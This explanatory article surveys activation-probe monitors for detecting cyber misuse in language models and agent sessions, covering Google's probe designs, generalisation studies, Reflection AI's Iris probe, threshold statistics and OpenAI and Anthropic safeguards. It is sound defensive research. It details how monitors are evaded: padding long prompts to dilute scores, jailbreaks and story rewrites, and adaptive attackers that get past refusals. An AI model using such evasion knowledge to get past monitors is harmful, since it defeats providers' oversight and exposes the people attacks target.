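Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens can hide a short harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose a prompt has 100,000 tokens, nearly all of them harmless code. The 50 tokens of a harmful request score +8 each, and the other 99,950 score −2. The average is (50 × 8 − 99,950 × 2)/100,000 = −1.995. Without the harmful request it would have been −2, and the sigmoid gives a probability of harm of about 12% in both cases. This dilution helps anyone who deliberately pads a request, but it also happens by accident, because programmers often paste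 in whole projects.

The other designs first pass each token's activations through a small neural network, which turns xⱼ into a shorter list, yⱼ. An attention probe then learns how much each token should count:

attention score = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) · (vₕ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) ]

Each h is a "head", a detector with its own learned weights qₕ and vₕ. The head scores each token j as vₕ·yⱼ, then averages these scores, weighting each by exp(qₕ·yⱼ).

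This reduces dilution but doesn't remove it. Suppose a probe with one head has learned to weight harmful tokens 20 times as heavily as harmless ones. If the same 50 harmful tokens appear in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the weighted average is about +3.1, which clearly flags the prompt. In the prompt of 100,000 tokens, the average is −1.9. The harmful tokens would need 500 times the weight to bring it above zero, and training only on short prompts does little to push a probe toward such an extreme ratio.

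Google's MultiMax probe drops the average altogether:

MultiMax score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Each head keeps only its highest-scoring token. With one head, the example scores +8 however much code surrounds the request. But a longer prompt is also more likely to contain a harmless token that scores high by accident. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so, this would affect about 0.1% of prompts with 1,000 tokens and 59% of prompts with 900,000.

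The rolling-window probe is a compromise. It calculates an attention average for every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. For one head:

window score at t = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ) · (v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ), with j running from t − 9 to t

rolling-window score = maxₜ (window score at t)

A window inside the harmful request contains only tokens that score +8, so the prompt scores +8 and the probability of harm is above 99.9%. A single odd token usually has less effect than in MultiMax, because its score is averaged with those of the nine other tokens in its window. Anthropic's probe averages over 16 tokens for the same reason. The recurrent probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* instead carries a memory forward from token to token.

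### Short training prompts, different test prompts

Google's researchers mostly looked for probe designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. Training on long prompts would have avoided some of the trouble, but the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the memory of Google's AI chips. When the researchers did train an attention probe on long prompts, it cost 22 times as much.

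The training set had about 3,200 examples, and only 41 were attacks spread over several turns. The researchers then tested the probes on prompts that differed from the training examples. They made long prompts by combining a request with whole code repositories. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the attack request came before the code, after it or just before the last repository. The multi-turn attacks were artificial conversations that began innocently and became openly malicious.

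The researchers also tested disguised attack requests. They applied published jailbreaks to the requests and, as a form of automated red-teaming, had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attacks as part of a story. A rewrite can lose the harmful meaning of the original, in which case a monitor would be right to let it through. To exclude such cases, the researchers counted a rewrite as a successful attack only if another model judged Gemini's reply to it to be at least as harmful as the reply that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request.

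The researchers used real prompts with personal details removed as ordinary traffic, and took the training and test prompts from different Google products. They set each probe's threshold on a separate validation set whose ordinary prompts had nothing to do with programming. The ordinary test prompts were all about programming, so a threshold that suited only casual chat would do badly on them.

To choose a threshold, the researchers combined the error rates into one number:

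weighted error = Σᵢ wᵢ · errorᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The weight wᵢ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. Because attacks are rare, one extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks of one kind.

The choice of weights matters a great deal. The researchers originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1. With that weight, the design they later selected flagged only 0.21% of ordinary short prompts, but it missed 39% of multi-turn attacks and 70% of the automated red-team prompts. They judged that too many misses and raised the weight to 5. The right weight depends on how many honest users a provider is willing to interrupt for each attack it stops, which no experiment can settle.

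### Results on long and disguised attacks

The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation set. They chose the rolling-window probe for further experiments. The table compares it with other probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the prompts as text and followed written instructions for spotting attacks.

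| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Red-team prompts missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean linear probe | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 43.39% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 35.50% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 7.76% | 0.4% | 30.50% | 44.78% |
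| Rolling-window probe (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 20.65% |

Dilution made the mean linear probe almost useless on long attacks, and the plain attention probe was not much better. The selected probe missed 3.03% of long attacks without training on any long prompts. It also avoided most of MultiMax's false alarms. One MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

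The mean linear probe may have scored lower in the other columns than it could have, because Google had tuned its training process for larger probes. On a set of unrelated public tasks, Google's linear probe had a median AUC of 0.814, while a linear classifier from earlier research reached 0.944. Better training would probably have helped with short prompts, but any probe that averages over a very long prompt will have trouble with dilution.

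The selected probe did much worse on attacks that developed over several turns, missing about a quarter of them, and on attacks that were part of a story, missing more than two-fifths. The shortage of multi-turn training examples may explain some of these misses. A probe with a running average, like one that Anthropic tested in 2025, missed only 5.41% of the multi-turn attacks but flagged 75.41% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security, apparently because it had learned to recognise the subject rather than the attack.

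The selected probe missed 2.41% of the attacks that used published jailbreaks, while Flash, which read the text, missed 8.74%. Flash had a lower weighted error overall, at 2.04% compared with 2.64% for the probe, but the probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run.

The researchers also searched for better designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. After about 2,500 attempts, it found a probe with a weighted error of 2.53%, too close to the selected probe's error to tell which was better. AlphaEvolve came up with something like MultiMax without having seen that design. However, the search used some long prompts to rank its candidates, so the long test prompts were a weaker test of generalization for the winning candidate than for the other probes.

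### A cascade with two thresholds

The selected probe can't work alone on a large service. If it flagged 0.7% of 10 million ordinary prompts a day, it would interrupt 70,000 of them. Google's researchers therefore combined it with a language model in a cascade that has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, the prompt goes through.
- If the score is between τ₁ and τ₂, a language model reads the prompt and decides.
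- If the score is at or above τ₂, the cascade flags the prompt without asking the language model.

With thresholds of −3 and 4, for example, a prompt that scores −5 goes straight through, one that scores 6 is flagged, and one that scores 1 goes to the language model.

Anthropic's cascade for weapons requests has no upper threshold, so its classifier can clear anything the probe flags. Google's upper threshold saves little computation, because few prompts score that high, but it can prevent mistakes. Flash missed more of the published jailbreaks than the probe did, so it would probably clear some attacks that the probe had caught if it reviewed these prompts. However, this also means that nothing corrects the probe's false alarms above the threshold.

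The lower threshold carries the risk that Anthropic's researchers had pointed out in 2025, that an attacker may only need to fool the probe.

Sending about 8% of queries to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or Flash alone. The paper's appendix gives the share as about 3% for the same settings, so the exact cost is unclear, but either share would be much cheaper than having Flash read every query. With other thresholds, the cascade still did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Beyond a certain point, sending more queries to Flash increased the error, because Flash overturned more of the probe's correct decisions than its incorrect ones.

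The confidence intervals are wide, and most of the cascades' intervals overlap. The researchers also tried many thresholds and picked the best results on the test data, which tends to favour settings that did well on that data by chance. There is fairly strong evidence that a cascade can roughly match Flash for a small part of the cost, but weaker evidence that it is more accurate than Flash.

The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro raised fewer false alarms than Flash but missed more short attacks (16.01% compared with 8.58%), and cascades with Flash did better at every level of cost. The researchers also tried eight alternatives to their original prompt, but none reduced both false alarms and misses.

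### Monitoring prompts but not replies

All of these results concern what the user sends. The probes read the prompt, including earlier turns of the conversation, and can raise a flag before Gemini starts to answer, which is the earliest a monitor can act within a single exchange.

A probe that reads only the prompt also has less evidence. A request for a story about a hacker may seem harmless until the reply contains a working attack. Anthropic's newer classifier, by contrast, reads the reply together with the prompt. Kramár and colleagues didn't test whether their probes could recognise a harmful reply or stop one partway through, but they call probes on the model's output an important subject for future research.

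The cost of computation would not be an obstacle. An attention probe seems to need all the earlier tokens again whenever a new one arrives, but the researchers show that each head can update its average directly:

new average = old average + β · (v·y − old average)

Here y belongs to the new token, and β is that token's share of the total attention weight so far. For each head, the system needs to store only the average and the total weight (in practice, its logarithm). The work per token is therefore the same after a million tokens as after ten. It is harder to collect examples of harmful and harmless replies that train the probe to make the right distinction.

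### Do probes detect harm or recognise datasets?

If a probe's harmful and harmless training examples come from different collections, they may also differ in length, tone or formatting, and any of these could be easier to learn than harmfulness. A probe that learned one of them instead would score well on new examples from the same collections but fail on real traffic.

*Activation Monitoring* had earlier reported that simple probes generalise about as well as strong text classifiers, but Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes generalised poorly. They trained probes on seven open-weight models, each time with one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but recognised only between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two unfamiliar collections.

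To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues then tested a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases. It was 84% to 100% accurate on the familiar collections. The usual test is therefore easy to pass without any understanding of harm, though this doesn't prove that the probes were counting words too.

In a more direct experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the prompts with something innocent but keep their form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts correctly and flagged the rest. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently been reacting to the phrasing of harmful requests in these collections. They also reacted to alarming words, and wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless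 prompts such as "How to kill a Python process".

When the researchers asked three of the models whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The models therefore had information about harmfulness that the probes hadn't learned to use.

These are serious failures, but the training was unusually poor. Each probe saw at most 500 prompts from one harmful source and 500 from one harmless source, and it read only the final token. With so little variety, it had no way to learn which differences mattered. Wang and colleagues conclude that shallow learning is inherent to probes because changing the layer or the type of classifier made little difference, but they didn't test whether more varied training would help.

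Fomin (2026), a researcher at the security company Zenity, used much more varied data in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collecting 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. They covered harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads), along with harmless prompts. In the usual kind of test, with every dataset represented in training, a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996. Fomin then left out one whole dataset at a time, trained the probe on the others and tested it on the missing one. The AUC fell to 0.912, which means that a random harmful prompt scored below a random harmless one about once in 11 comparisons, up from about once in 250.

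The drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four models, and results for individual datasets were hard to predict. In one dataset, probes caught 98.9% of the attacks using Llama's activations but none using those of a small Qwen model. A provider that relied on the usual test would not have detected these problems.

Some of the drop may come from the probe recognising datasets. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could often classify a prompt correctly by identifying its dataset. This would be easy, since a separate classifier identified the dataset from the activations 89% of the time. But Fomin also found a large drop on datasets containing both kinds of prompt. Removing 14 internal features that looked like shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and none of seven standard remedies eliminated the drop. Fomin therefore doesn't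 claim that shortcuts cause it.

Varied training did produce a much better probe than those in *False Sense of Security*, though. Fomin's results also qualify the finding that models judge harm well when asked, and show that distribution shift is a problem for text monitors too. When asked directly, Llama caught 85.8% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 69.7% for the probe. But it caught only 7.1% of instructions hidden in emails and other documents, compared with 66.7% for the probe. Different wording could raise Llama's figure to 93% on a similar test, but it then raised too many false alarms to be usable.

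A partial remedy is to ask the model to classify the prompt, and to read the probe at that point. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction to do this after the user's text, then discarded it so that it couldn't affect the reply. On datasets the probe hadn't trained on, this raised the average AUC by up to about 4 points, depending on the model. It also helped attention and MultiMax probes. Using the labels "A" and "B" in the instruction worked about as well as using "malicious" and "benign". The instruction seems to make different kinds of prompt easier to separate, but David and Fomin don't claim that the probe then recognises harm itself.

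### How far Google's tests answer the objection

Google's tests rule out the simplest explanation, that the probe reacts to hacking vocabulary. The selected probe flagged 6.71% of short hard negatives and 11.48% of multi-turn ones, far below the 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that misled the probes in *False Sense of Security*. Google had included harmless security questions in the training data, which is a sensible remedy but makes these low rates less surprising.

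Like the harmful long prompts, the harmless ones contain a request and several code repositories, so the probe can't tell them apart just by detecting the repositories. The ordinary traffic came from a different Google product than the traffic used in training, so the low false-positive rate is unlikely to depend on the habits of one group of users.

The attacks are less independent of the training data. Of 2,147 long attack prompts, the researchers removed 1,711 whose requests were also in the training set. The remaining 436 probably came from the same collection and may share its style. The researchers varied the length, the number of turns and the way requests were disguised, but didn't hold out a whole source of attacks as Fomin did. The 3.03% miss rate is therefore good evidence that the probe can find a familiar kind of request in a very long prompt, but weaker evidence that it can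 find requests from people who write differently.

The story rewrites come closest to testing this, because they keep the purpose of an attack and change its wording. The selected probe missed 42.46% of them, which suggests that it still depends partly on a request's wording. Some of the rewrites must be hard to recognise, since Flash missed 20.65% of them too.

Kramár and colleagues write that jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks remain difficult and that their methods do little against an attacker who adapts to the monitor. Their paper gives no figures from the deployed probes, such as how many users they flag or how many of those flags are correct. Google has since moved on to newer models, including the one in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Each new model needs its own probe and new tests. Google could make those tests more demanding by using real prompts from accounts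 it has banned for hacking and keeping all of those prompts out of the training data.

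## Activation monitors for long agent sessions

Google tested its probes on prompts, which a monitor can check before the model does anything. An agent keeps acting after the prompt, sometimes for hours, and most of the record of its session consists of its reasoning, the commands it runs and their results. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* describes the Iris Cyber Probe, a monitor for cyberattacks that runs on Beam, a language model developed by the American company Reflection AI. To train the probe, the company collected more than 50,000 session records, with a median length of 18,600 tokens and a maximum of 221,000.

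### Finding the harmful part of a session

A provider can ban an account after a session knowing only that the session contained something harmful, but to intervene while the agent is working, it also needs to know where in the session the harm occurs. Suppose a user has an agent update some software and then asks it to steal passwords from another company's server. The monitor should flag that request so that the provider's system can steer the model towards a refusal. If the model refuses, the monitor's score should fall so that the refusal reaches the user and legitimate work can continue. If the model goes along with the request, the monitor should flag its reasoning or its command in time to stop the theft.

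One score for the whole session can't guide these decisions, because most parts of even a malicious session are harmless. Reflection AI divides each session's record into parts, each containing a distinct request, action or explanation. Its error rates imply that only about a third of the parts in its harmful test sessions were themselves harmful.

To test whether labelling the parts of a session mattered, Reflection AI trained the same kind of probe twice, once with a label for every part and once with a single label per session. It compared them using a version of AUC that counts only thresholds at which the monitor flags at most 10% of harmless cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe trained on labelled parts scored 0.900 at identifying harmful requests and 0.863 at identifying harmful behaviour by the model. The probe trained on session labels scored 0.641 and 0.614, but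 it was slightly better at identifying which sessions contained harm, at 0.958 compared with 0.947. Two other training settings showed the same pattern. A provider that tested its probes only on whole sessions would therefore have chosen the one that was much worse at detecting when to interrupt.

### A probe with a memory

For each token, the Iris probe takes 5,120 activations from one of Beam's layers and compresses them to 64 numbers. It uses these to update a memory of 128 numbers, which it carries through the session. The whole probe has about 350,000 parameters, and more than nine-tenths of them do the compressing. Each number m in the memory changes like this:

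mₜ = (1 − gₜ) · mₜ₋₁ + gₜ · cₜ

Here cₜ is a new value calculated from the current token, and gₜ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old value that cₜ replaces. The harm score is sigmoid(w·m + b), as in a linear probe, except that m is the memory instead of a single token's activations.

If g never changed, this would be a running average like the one in Anthropic's weapons probe. In the Iris probe, g depends on the token, so the probe can learn which tokens should affect its memory most. Suppose one memory number is 0 when a user asks for stolen passwords, and a key token in the request has g = 0.8 and c = 5. The memory rises to 4. The next ten tokens are unimportant, each with g = 0.01 and c = 0, and lower it only to about 3.6. Then the model begins to refuse, and a token with g = 0.7 and c = −3 lowers the memory to about −1. With a fixed g, the memory would either fade faster after the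 request or change more slowly after the refusal.

This design is a minGRU, a simple recurrent network that updates a memory token by token. It does the same amount of work for each token however long the session has lasted.

The training data contained just over a million labelled parts, about 234,000 of them harmful. Some came from an automated red-teaming system in which one model played a malicious user against an agent. The attacking model could adapt to refusals or return to an earlier point in the session and try something else. The agent's tools ran either in an isolated computer environment or in one simulated by another model. Reflection AI added about 28,000 conversations from deployment and 7,000 from outside suppliers Gray Swan and Handshake.

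A language model then split each conversation into parts, and a judge model answered a series of policy questions about each part. If an answer was uncertain, the judge followed both possibilities and labelled the part only if they led to the same verdict. A part could include both a harmful command and the reasoning that led to it, so a flag raised during the reasoning counted as correct.

The same procedure produced the labels for the test set, so the probe's recall measures how well it agrees with a much slower AI judge, which may be wrong.

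### Accuracy on sessions and their parts

Reflection AI set each monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a validation set, then repeated this with a 1% limit. It tested the monitors on 6,282 other agent sessions and, separately, on 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. Three general-purpose language models served as text monitors. They read each part of an agent session with what came before it and scored it from 0 to 100. They scored each coding session as a whole.

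| Monitor | Harmful parts caught (5% setting) | Harmless parts flagged (5%) | Harmful sessions caught (5%) | Harmful parts caught (1% setting) | Coding sessions flagged (5%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 93.1% | 10.83% | 94.1% | 65.0% | 0.56% |
| Probe without a memory | 83.3% | 8.74% | 92.7% | 50.3% | 0.65% |
| Attention probe | 88.4% | 16.73% | 93.0% | 43.4% | 1.62% |
| Kimi K3 reading text | 72.7% | 7.21% | 92.6% | 27.7% | 0.03% |
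| GLM-5.3 Flash reading text | 60.6% | 5.11% | 90.7% | 36.8% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reading text | 52.0% | 3.47% | 85.8% | 13.9% | 0.09% |

The Iris probe and Kimi K3 were almost equally good at recognising harmful sessions, but the probe was better at finding the harmful parts within them. It found 92.4% of the harmful parts in the model's own reasoning, replies and commands, compared with 67.5% for Kimi K3. The gap was smaller for users' requests, where the probe found 94.7% and Kimi K3 found 84.9%.

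In one session from the red-teaming system, the user presented the destruction of a billing database as routine clean-up. Neither monitor flagged the first step, which was only to list what was there. When the user asked the agent to make the data unrecoverable, the probe flagged the request, the model's reasoning and the command. Kimi K3 scored the request 55 out of 100 and the model's response 50, both below its thresholds. Reflection AI picked this example to illustrate the difference, so it isn't evidence of how often the monitors differ this way.

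Reflection AI trained the probe for this task, while the text monitors had only written instructions, so the comparison favours the probe in that respect. The text monitors did better than the probe on single requests outside agent sessions when the limit on false alarms was strict.

The probe flagged 10.83% of the parts that the judge labelled harmless, and nearly all of these flags were in sessions that also contained harm. In those sessions it flagged 21.0% of the harmless parts, compared with 0.80% in entirely harmless sessions. When the researchers read some of these flagged parts from harmful sessions, many seemed harmful, so the judge may have missed them. But the rate would also be higher in harmful sessions if the probe's score were slow to fall after a harmful request, and such a probe would sometimes block a refusal.

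The 1% setting missed many harmful parts but still caught 80.2% of the harmful sessions, and it flagged only 0.09% of the coding sessions. If a provider had 10 million agent sessions a day, 1,000 of them malicious, and the probe did as well on them as in these tests, the 5% setting would catch 941 malicious sessions and wrongly flag about 56,000 others. The 1% setting would catch 802 and wrongly flag about 9,000. Precision would be about 1.7% at the 5% setting and 8% at the 1% setting, so the provider would need a second monitor to check the flags at either setting.

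Real traffic was also harder for the probe than simulated attacks. At the 1% setting, it caught 92.1% of the harmful sessions from the red-teaming system but only 72.7% of those from deployment. When trained on simulated attacks alone, the probe scored 0.698 on deployment and supplier data by the same restricted AUC, compared with 0.836 when a training set of similar size included examples from those sources. These results support Fomin's finding that a probe can do well on familiar datasets and much worse on others.

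### When the first flag came

The probe caught 94.1% of harmful sessions, though not necessarily early. To check its timing, Reflection AI compared the first part that the probe flagged at the 5% setting with the first part that the judge had labelled harmful in each of the 2,828 harmful sessions in the test.

| First flag | Sessions | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the first harmful part | 279 | 9.9% |
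| Within the first harmful part | 1,586 | 56.1% |
| After the first harmful part | 795 | 28.1% |
| Never | 168 | 5.9% |

The probe had flagged 1,865 sessions, or 66%, by the end of the first harmful part. A provider that counted only the final result would miss the delay in more than a quarter of the sessions.

A flag in a later part may still come in time. If the first harmful part is the user's request, a flag on the model's reasoning about it comes before the agent has done anything. Harmful sessions also had about nine harmful parts on average, so a flag on the second or third could prevent most of the work. But a later flag could also come after the agent had deleted a database. The results don't show how many tokens or minutes had passed before the 795 late flags, or what the agent had done in the meantime.

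Flags within the first harmful part are also ambiguous. If that part contains reasoning followed by a command, a flag on the reasoning could come in time to stop the command, but a flag on the last token might come too late. A provider can avoid this problem by holding each command until the probe has scored all of it.

Some of the 279 early flags probably caught real signs of a coming attack, or harm that the judge had missed. Others may have been false alarms that happened to occur in a malicious session. Those false alarms would still have drawn attention to the right user, but they aren't evidence that the probe can predict an attack.

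Even the late flags are early compared with log analysis. They came later in the same session, whereas Anthropic took up to two weeks to detect the 2025 espionage campaign. But the test only records when the score crossed a threshold. Whether that stops an attack depends on an automatic response, because the whole advantage could be lost if a person has to read the flag first.

### Recorded attacks on Beam

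Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, also supplied records from Shade, its automated attacker, which adapts its approach during an attack. Shade had made 15,507 attempts to get Beam to carry out 88 kinds of harmful behaviour, and 1,282 (8.27%) succeeded. Reflection AI then ran the probe at the 5% setting on the successful attempts. It flagged 1,171 before Beam began its answer and another 24 while Beam was answering, leaving 87 unflagged, or 0.56% of all attempts.

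This reduction is large, but someone who wants one particular result can keep trying. Without the probe, Shade succeeded at least once with 77 of the 88 behaviours. With it, Shade still had at least one unflagged success with 16 of them. Repeated attempts would probably attract attention, though. At these average rates, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed about eight times, and the probe would miss one or none of those successes. A monitor that tracks accounts would then have several flags to use.

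A more serious limitation is that Shade attacked Beam without the probe in place, so it learned to get past Beam's refusals but had no reason to look for wording that also kept the probe's score low. Real users of a protected model would get some feedback even without seeing a score, because they would notice when the system stopped them. Anthropic's automated attacker Anvil found ways past classifiers that had held up well against people, so the Iris probe's 0.56% is best read as its result against attackers who don't know it is there.

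### The cost of scoring every token

The probe needs about 690,000 arithmetic operations per token. Beam needs roughly 46 billion, counting two for each of the 23 billion parameters it uses at a time. The probe's arithmetic should therefore add almost no overhead, but the system also has to move the activations to the probe and hold back each token until its score arrives.

Reflection AI measured how the probe affected Beam's speed on four of Nvidia's B300 chips with up to 64 users at once. Sharing one of these chips with the probe reduced Beam's tokens per second by at most 8%. With 64 users the reduction was 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth chip of its own cut the loss to 0.6%. The paper's abstract gives this last figure, but it requires a quarter more hardware, and output per chip falls by about a fifth. Sharing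 is probably better for a provider with few chips to spare.

Either option takes far less compute than having a large model reread the session at every step. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, and in this test it had to judge every part separately.

### Why a good score may not make a usable alarm

AUC summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds, but an alarm uses only one. In a set of 100 harmless sessions and ten harmful ones, for example, seven harmless sessions might score highest, followed by the ten harmful ones and then the other 93 harmless ones. A random harmful session outscores a random harmless one 93% of the time, so the AUC is 0.93. Yet if the provider can tolerate false alarms on at most 5% of harmless sessions, the threshold has to fall among the top seven scores, and the alarm misses all ten harmful sessions.

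*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* describes a probe that tried to predict whether an agent would follow instructions that an attacker had hidden in the result of a tool call. The probe had an AUC of 0.92, but with a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 positive cases. This shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often, because the agent used a small model and the study's plan had required at least 40 positive cases. In two other tests, monitors that combined activations with visible text had AUCs of 0.957 and 0.935, and caught 64% and 72% of the cases at the 5% setting.

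Small error rates also build up over a session. If a monitor has a false-positive rate of p per decision and makes n independent decisions about a harmless session, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless decisions and its errors are independent, it has a 40.1% chance of flagging at least one in ten decisions. Reflection AI reduced this problem by setting its thresholds for whole sessions. Its harmless test sessions had about 13 parts each, calculated from its error rates. The probe wrongly flagged 0.80% of those parts. If these false flags had been independent, the probe would have interrupted about 10% of the sessions. It interrupted 5.44%, probably because false flags tend to occur together.

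However, a user's risk of being falsely flagged grows with the number of sessions. Someone who runs 20 coding sessions a month, each with a 0.56% chance of a false flag, has about an 11% chance of at least one that month.

Setting the threshold also requires enough harmless examples. Suppose a provider sets it at the highest score among m independent harmless sessions. If 5% of all harmless sessions would score above some level, the chance that none of the m sessions does is 0.95 to the power m. This drops below 5% at m = 59, so *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives 59 as the minimum for 95% confidence that false alarms stay within 5%. The same formula gives 299 sessions for a limit of 1% and about 6,000 for 0.05%, the share of traffic that Anthropic's weapons classifiers flagged. One of the paper's tests had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few even for a 10% limit, so the paper's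 rule was to set no threshold.

Reflection AI had 3,846 harmless validation sessions, but some were related, so the effective number is smaller. If all the sessions had been independent, 3,846 would have been ample for its two settings.

None of this helps if the harmless traffic in use differs from the harmless traffic in validation. In the study of hidden instructions, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0%. The Iris probe's 5% setting flagged 0.56% of the ordinary coding sessions, 6.93% of the harmless sessions from deployment and 19.30% of the harmless sessions from Gray Swan, though the last figure comes from a small sample and is very uncertain. Still, a provider can't assume that "5%" will hold for its own users. It would need to check the rate on its own traffic, and again whenever that traffic changes. A company with many security professionals as customers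 should expect considerably more false alarms than one that serves web developers.

### Goodfire's and OpenAI's probes

Two other companies described activation monitors in the same autumn. In October 2026 Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting what happens inside models, wrote about training and deploying monitors that read the activations of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to detect cyberattacks. Reflection AI's test, in which a Kimi K3 text monitor caught 72.7% of harmful parts, did not measure how well these activation monitors work.

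Goodfire had also built its probes into the software that runs the model, according to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, but did not release that work openly. Reflection AI published instructions for adding its own probe to SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running models. Such instructions matter most for models with public weights, which many companies offer to customers. Each company has access to the activations from its own traffic and is responsible for any monitoring. It needs a probe made for the model it runs, and someone who runs a private copy can leave the probe out.

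OpenAI published the design of its activation classifiers in November 2026. They use an attention probe, like some of those Google tested, with an added decay that presumably makes older tokens count for less. If each step back multiplied a token's weight by 0.99, a token 500 places earlier would keep less than 1% of its weight. This would limit dilution in a long session, but the classifier might miss a revealing request made much earlier. The Iris probe can in principle retain such a request, because it learns when to replace what is in its memory.

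OpenAI trains its classifiers with one label for each turn. This is more precise than a label for the whole session, but an agent's turn can include many commands, and a turn label doesn't identify the harmful one.

In Reflection AI's tests, an attention probe found fewer harmful parts than the Iris probe and flagged more harmless ones. That version had no decay, and Reflection AI trained it on its own labels, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI's classifiers are worse. A fair comparison would test both on the same sessions and model, with the same limit on false alarms.

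### OpenAI's safeguards for Astra users

OpenAI says it significantly improved its defences against cyber abuse, partly by adding activation classifiers for GPT-5.6. The activation classifiers supplement the model's refusals, other classifiers and later searches for abuse.

Missing a malicious session became more dangerous with Astra. Notebookcheck reports that during OpenAI's testing the model found two unknown flaws in V8, a program that runs JavaScript, and combined them into a working exploit. Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level on OpenAI's scale of cyber capability, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and OpenAI planned to offer its most advanced cybersecurity features only to a small group of testers. This restriction protects against a weakness that all the probes share, because ordinary users still don't have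 the most dangerous tools if a monitor misses the first harmful part of a session.

The restriction doesn't cover everything Astra can do for ordinary users, so OpenAI also monitors their sessions as they run. Notebookcheck reported that the extra safeguards can stop a ChatGPT task partway through. This is meant to stop malicious users, but for an honest user, a false alarm three hours into a task is much more disruptive than a refusal at the start.

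OpenAI designed the Astra safeguards to prevent both unauthorised actions by the model and abuse by its users. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar chain for its own staff's use of agents, with activation probes followed by several automated reviews before people respond. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also treats the two problems together when it discusses models in public use. The two problems call for different responses once the provider knows the cause, but a command that would steal passwords needs stopping in either case, and a monitor that locates the command can stop it before anyone knows whether the user or the model is responsible.

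## Claude's assessments of its own conversations

An activation probe takes little extra compute because it reuses what the model has already computed, but it is a tiny classifier compared with the model itself. In October 2026 Anthropic described a technique that reuses the same computation but has the whole model judge the conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) calls this technique self-assessment.

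After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude answers with a compact assessment that states:

- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
- what kind of harm it involves
- how high a priority it should have for human review
- whether Claude refused
- what led to the assessment, in one sentence

A request can count as potentially harmful if it may break any part of Anthropic's usage policy, so self-assessment covers far more than the weapons classifiers do. The user sees neither the instruction to assess the conversation nor Claude's answer. According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, both are also left out of the context for later turns, so an assessment can't affect Claude's next reply.

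### From an assessment to a reviewer

Assessments all have the same fields, so software can store, sort and count them. 凤凰网 reports that each night the system groups the day's flags by organisation, and that accounts with several high-priority flags in one day go to Anthropic's safety team. The refusal field should help the team distinguish users who only tried to get harmful help from those who got it. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), the company can respond to a suspected violation with a warning, slower or limited access, suspension or a permanent ban.

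Ranking and grouping flags matter because misuse is rare, so most individual flags would probably be wrong. At a 1% false-positive rate, a large customer with 50,000 harmless conversations a day would get about 500 false flags, and ranking accounts by their number of flags would put the biggest customers in front of reviewers every day. Fifty flags from an account with 60 conversations are much more suspicious. Counting only high-priority flags should also help, if harmless conversations seldom get a high score.

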